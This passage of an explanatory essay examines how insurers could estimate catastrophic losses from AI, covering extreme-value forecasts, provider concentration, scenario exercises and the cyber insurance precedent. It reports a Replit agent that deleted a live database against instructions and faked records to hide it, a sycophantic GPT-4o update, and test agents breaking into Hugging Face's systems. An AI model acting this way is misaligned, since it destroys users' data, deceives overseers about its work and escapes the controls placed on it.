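| Harmful-answer probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment | 20 | 300 |

The extreme value method is clearly better, as expected when only the largest values matter. It underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. But its typical error was still large, at a factor of 50. Its forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If the typical error of 50 describes the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

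Deployment differs from these tests in two ways that matter for insurers. Jones and colleagues forecast to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries a day. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, which again assumes stationarity, but real attackers change their methods when a model refuses them.

The forecast also gives only the probability of a harmful answer, which is several steps short of a loss. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the extrapolation error at the top of the scale, but a dollar loss has no such ceiling. The method can therefore supply only one input to a catastrophe model.

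### One failure, thousands of claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Records from many companies therefore contain much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated records would, as with river gauges hit by the same storm.

Concentration also raises the 250-year loss itself. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for up to $10 million each, and each company has a 2% chance a year of a full loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 20 claims a year, and the 250-year loss is about 33 claims, or $330 million. Now suppose the three providers each serve 267 of the companies, and each provider has a 0.5% chance a year of a failure that causes a full loss at every customer. The chance that at least one provider fails is about 1.5% a year, so the 250-year loss is at least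 about $2.7 billion, eight times as much.

The loss in the example could be smaller, because each provider runs several families of models that tend to fail differently, and most developers of AI applications keep a rival's model ready as a backup. If half of the customers switched in time, it would halve. But a backup helps only when somebody notices the failure. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and withdrew it a week later. A subtler fault might stay in use for longer.

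Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They consider this concentration of risk the clearest new problem for insurers, and think most other AI threats resemble familiar risks. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

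Companies that use different AI models can still suffer losses from the same cause. Three firms provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. A single appeals court ruling could widen liability for every insured company at once; shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents from different companies also interact, and one that acts on bad information can pass it to others. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full time.

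Pooling works better for the cost of ordinary incidents. A chatbot that leaks customer data or copies copyrighted text creates much the same liability as an employee who does the same, so insurers can estimate the cost from claims that had nothing to do with AI. They can learn little from those claims about catastrophes, which may have no counterpart among human errors.

### Event sets built from causes

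Catastrophe modellers can extend a short storm record with evidence from sediments and historical chronicles. No such evidence exists for AI failures because the technology is too new, so the remaining way to extend the record is to simulate events from their causes.

For routine losses, Trout and colleagues propose multiplying severity, probability of failure and usage. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how badly it can fail, indicates severity. Tests under normal conditions give the probability of failure, and the provider's data give usage. The tests measure the current system, which is an advantage over claims data when systems change every few months.

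The amount of testing needed is a problem, though. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a serious failure, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3% per run. An agent that handles 200,000 transactions a year could still fail up to 600 times. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take 600,000 clean runs, and any change to the agent could make those results out of date.

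Catastrophes need a longer chain of causes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented attack on the New York subway in which a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent, and leaves underwriters to estimate the probabilities. The right-hand column of the table lists possible sources for those estimates.

| Step | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| An attacker turns to an AI model for help | Police and intelligence records, the provider's logs |
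| The model gives usable help | Tests extrapolated to deployment |
| The attacker succeeds in making the weapon | Exercises in which teams play the attackers |
| The release harms many people | Passenger counts, models of how the substance spreads |
| Insurers pay | Policy terms and the cost of past medical claims |

The evidence for the middle steps goes out of date fastest. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks with and without a language model. The model made little difference. That result holds for the language models of the time, and a modeller who applies it to 2026 models is assuming that two years of progress changed nothing.

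Errors also multiply along the chain. Suppose the frequency of attempts and each of the next three probabilities are uncertain by a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of nine. With a best estimate of 1 in 250, the range would be about 1 in 28 to 1 in 2,250.

Trout and colleagues want modelling firms, research institutes and regulators to build formal AI catastrophe scenarios. Each scenario would define the event, trace how losses spread from company to company, and estimate the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks.

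### Caps on use, access and cover

Physics sets a rough upper limit on a hurricane's wind speed, but the only limits on AI losses are those that contracts and developers impose, and each applies to one kind of loss.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) treats AI subscriptions as insurance policies with a limit. Customers pay a fixed price and use varying amounts of computing, and usage caps limit the seller's cost per customer. The seller's total cost therefore cannot exceed the sum of the caps, and it is normally far lower. This bound covers only the cost of computing, and an agent can do great harm with very little computing. In one case cited by Trout and colleagues, a coding agent from the software company Replit had instructions to change nothing, but it deleted a company's live database and faked about 4,000 records to hide the loss.

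Policy limits cap what an insurer pays, which can make its own 250-year loss easier to estimate. If an insurer has promised to pay at most $2 billion in total, and the probability of an event that uses up the full amount is above 0.4% a year, then its 250-year loss is $2 billion, however large the damage. The insurer only has to judge whether that probability is above 0.4%.

An insurer can estimate its maximum loss by adding up policy limits only if it knows which policies would pay. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Adding up the limits on only the policies written for AI would miss most of the exposure. Insurers have started to write exclusions, which lower their maximum loss by shifting the losses to their customers.

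Developers can also restrict who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave companies that run critical infrastructure early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, so that they could repair their systems before a wider release. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Restricting access makes an attack less likely, but this protection fades as other developers build similar models, and it does not limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

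Nobody has proposed a credible ceiling on the damage AI could do to society. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it. For comparison, they estimate that the faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 cost the US tens of billions of dollars, the September 2001 attacks about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

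### The Hugging Face break-in as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in did not become a catastrophe, but an analyst could count it as a fraction of one, as US nuclear regulators do with incidents at power plants.

The fraction of incidents that would lead to a catastrophic loss is hard to estimate. If an analyst expects one incident a year and gives each a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic loss, the catastrophe has a return period of 100 years. At 1 in 10,000, it is 10,000 years. The nuclear regulator narrows the equivalent range for nuclear incidents with risk models of individual plants, but no comparable model exists of everything that could prevent an escaped agent from causing a major loss.

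The common steps are easier to measure. Developers could count how often agents leave their test environment, how long it takes anyone to notice, and how often the agents reach another company's systems. Analysts could use these rates in the causal chains above and check them without waiting for a catastrophe.

The counts would have to include every incident that meets a fixed rule, but companies have reasons not to report. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous database for near misses, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents in some cases, but much of the information will go only to regulators.

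### Scenario writers and underwriters

With so little data, most of the numbers have to come from experts. Analysts could use Cooke's method to test these experts with seed questions about AI, such as how many hours a model provider was out of service last quarter, what share of unpublished test runs ended with an agent breaking its instructions, and how much a recent data leak cost. These questions resolve within months, so analysts could collect seeds much faster than earthquake specialists can. The seeds would still test experts only on ordinary quantities, and an expert who understood last year's models may be wrong about this year's.

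Some testing seems overdue. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked the better-run companies, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference between the two surveys.

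Experts can estimate an event's probability only after somebody has thought of the event. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those already observed, those only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. They want to move events from the third category to the second by having one group write detailed scenarios and a group of underwriters quantify them.

Their model is a yearly exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme. It gave insurers a story about a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asked what their policies would pay. The proposed process for AI has six steps:

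1. An agency writes one detailed catastrophe scenario.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and its cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the figure.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the process repeats.

The combined figure is the average annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writers and underwriters should work independently. Writers who knew which stories the underwriters found plausible might stop writing the others, and underwriters who had helped write a vivid story might overestimate how likely it is.

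An insurer could also treat the scenarios as a small event set and read a 250-year loss from it. The table shows an example with three scenarios and made-up figures.

| Scenario | Annual rate | Loss ($ billions) | Rate of this loss or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 0.1% | 60 | 0.1% |
| Malicious instructions spread between companies' agents | 0.5% | 10 | 0.6% |
| A model provider fails for several days | 2% | 2 | 2.6% |

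The average annual loss is $150 million, and the 250-year loss is $10 billion. The 250-year loss would fall to $2 billion if the spreading instructions were a third as likely, and rise to $60 billion if the grid attack were five times as likely. Between these two cases, the average annual loss changes by a factor of about three and the 250-year loss by a factor of thirty. Threefold or fivefold errors in the estimated probabilities seem quite possible for events that have never happened.

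Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the risk. An analyst who thought of events making up 30% of the risk in the table would miss $105 million of the $150 million. But the proof treats the underwriters' estimates as the standard and assumes that their errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate the risk from frightening events, adding more of these events makes the total less accurate.

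The level of detail also makes it hard to estimate how often such an event would happen. An attack at one named corner on one named morning has a probability close to zero, so underwriters have to judge the rate of all similar attacks, and the story does not define which attacks count as similar. The terrorism exercise avoids this problem because participants mainly estimate losses. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates cannot be checked against reality unless the event happens, and that people who have imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident about ones they have not imagined.

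### Cyber insurance as the nearest precedent

Cyber insurers have had about three decades to deal with a young, changing risk that has a few shared points of failure. Early cyber policies were also unclear. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, insurers found that they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies not written to cover them, and Lloyd's required its property reinsurance contracts to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly by 2020, according to Leung and colleagues. AI insurance is now at a similar stage.

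Insurers' results on cyber risk still differ widely. Trout and colleagues compared loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes to claims and legal defence, at the twenty largest US cyber insurers. The best quartile's ratios were on average 29% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues attribute the best insurers' results to better checks on their customers. That is probably part of the reason, but sorting insurers by results would produce a gap even if all were equally skilled.

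These ratios mostly reflect frequent losses, which insurers can learn from. For a widespread cyber catastrophe, modellers also rely on scenarios, and their estimates depend heavily on which losses they count. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years if companies stopped using AI and insurers withdrew their cover.

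### Rough estimates and false precision

Supporters of rough estimates argue that insurers will price the risk even without them, because silent cover prices it at zero. Carpenter and colleagues expect specific scenarios to temper both complacency and panic, since a vague fear is harder to discount than a scenario whose steps can be checked. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that an insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to inspect AI developers and reward safer ones, even if its prices are inexact. He proposes a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together, to cover their catastrophic risks.

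Critics of regulation by insurance say that insurers competing for customers have underpriced risks and encouraged box-ticking. A more basic problem is that estimating a probability requires a list of possible events. Carpenter and colleagues accept that no complete list exists for AI, so any estimate of total losses leaves out an unknown amount. Readers also can't tell from a figure such as "$10 billion, once in 250 years" whether it comes from 10,000 simulated hurricane seasons or from three scenarios.

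An estimate can also seem more certain than its assumptions justify. Trout and colleagues state that some $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. They calculated this figure by lowering the country's score on an AI readiness index by 0.06 in one case and raising it by 0.02 in another, then scaling a published growth forecast to match. Other equally reasonable changes to the score would give a very different total.

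A rough estimate is enough for some decisions but not others. In the example with three model providers, the insurer should limit its exposure to provider failures if it thinks the chance of one is above 0.4% a year, and it can justify doing so without knowing whether the chance is 1% or 5%. It needs a more precise estimate to set a fair premium for the same cover, because the premium would be five times higher at 5% than at 1%.

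Both sides cite nuclear power. Trout and colleagues report that insurers priced nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very little data, partly because they employed engineers who inspected the plants. Accidents were so rare, though, that the record is a weak test of those prices. Trout and colleagues also estimate that a nuclear plant takes about 50 years to go through the cycle of development, use and learning, while an AI agent takes about eight months. Insurers of AI will therefore get feedback much faster than nuclear insurers did, but their inspections will also go out of date more quickly.
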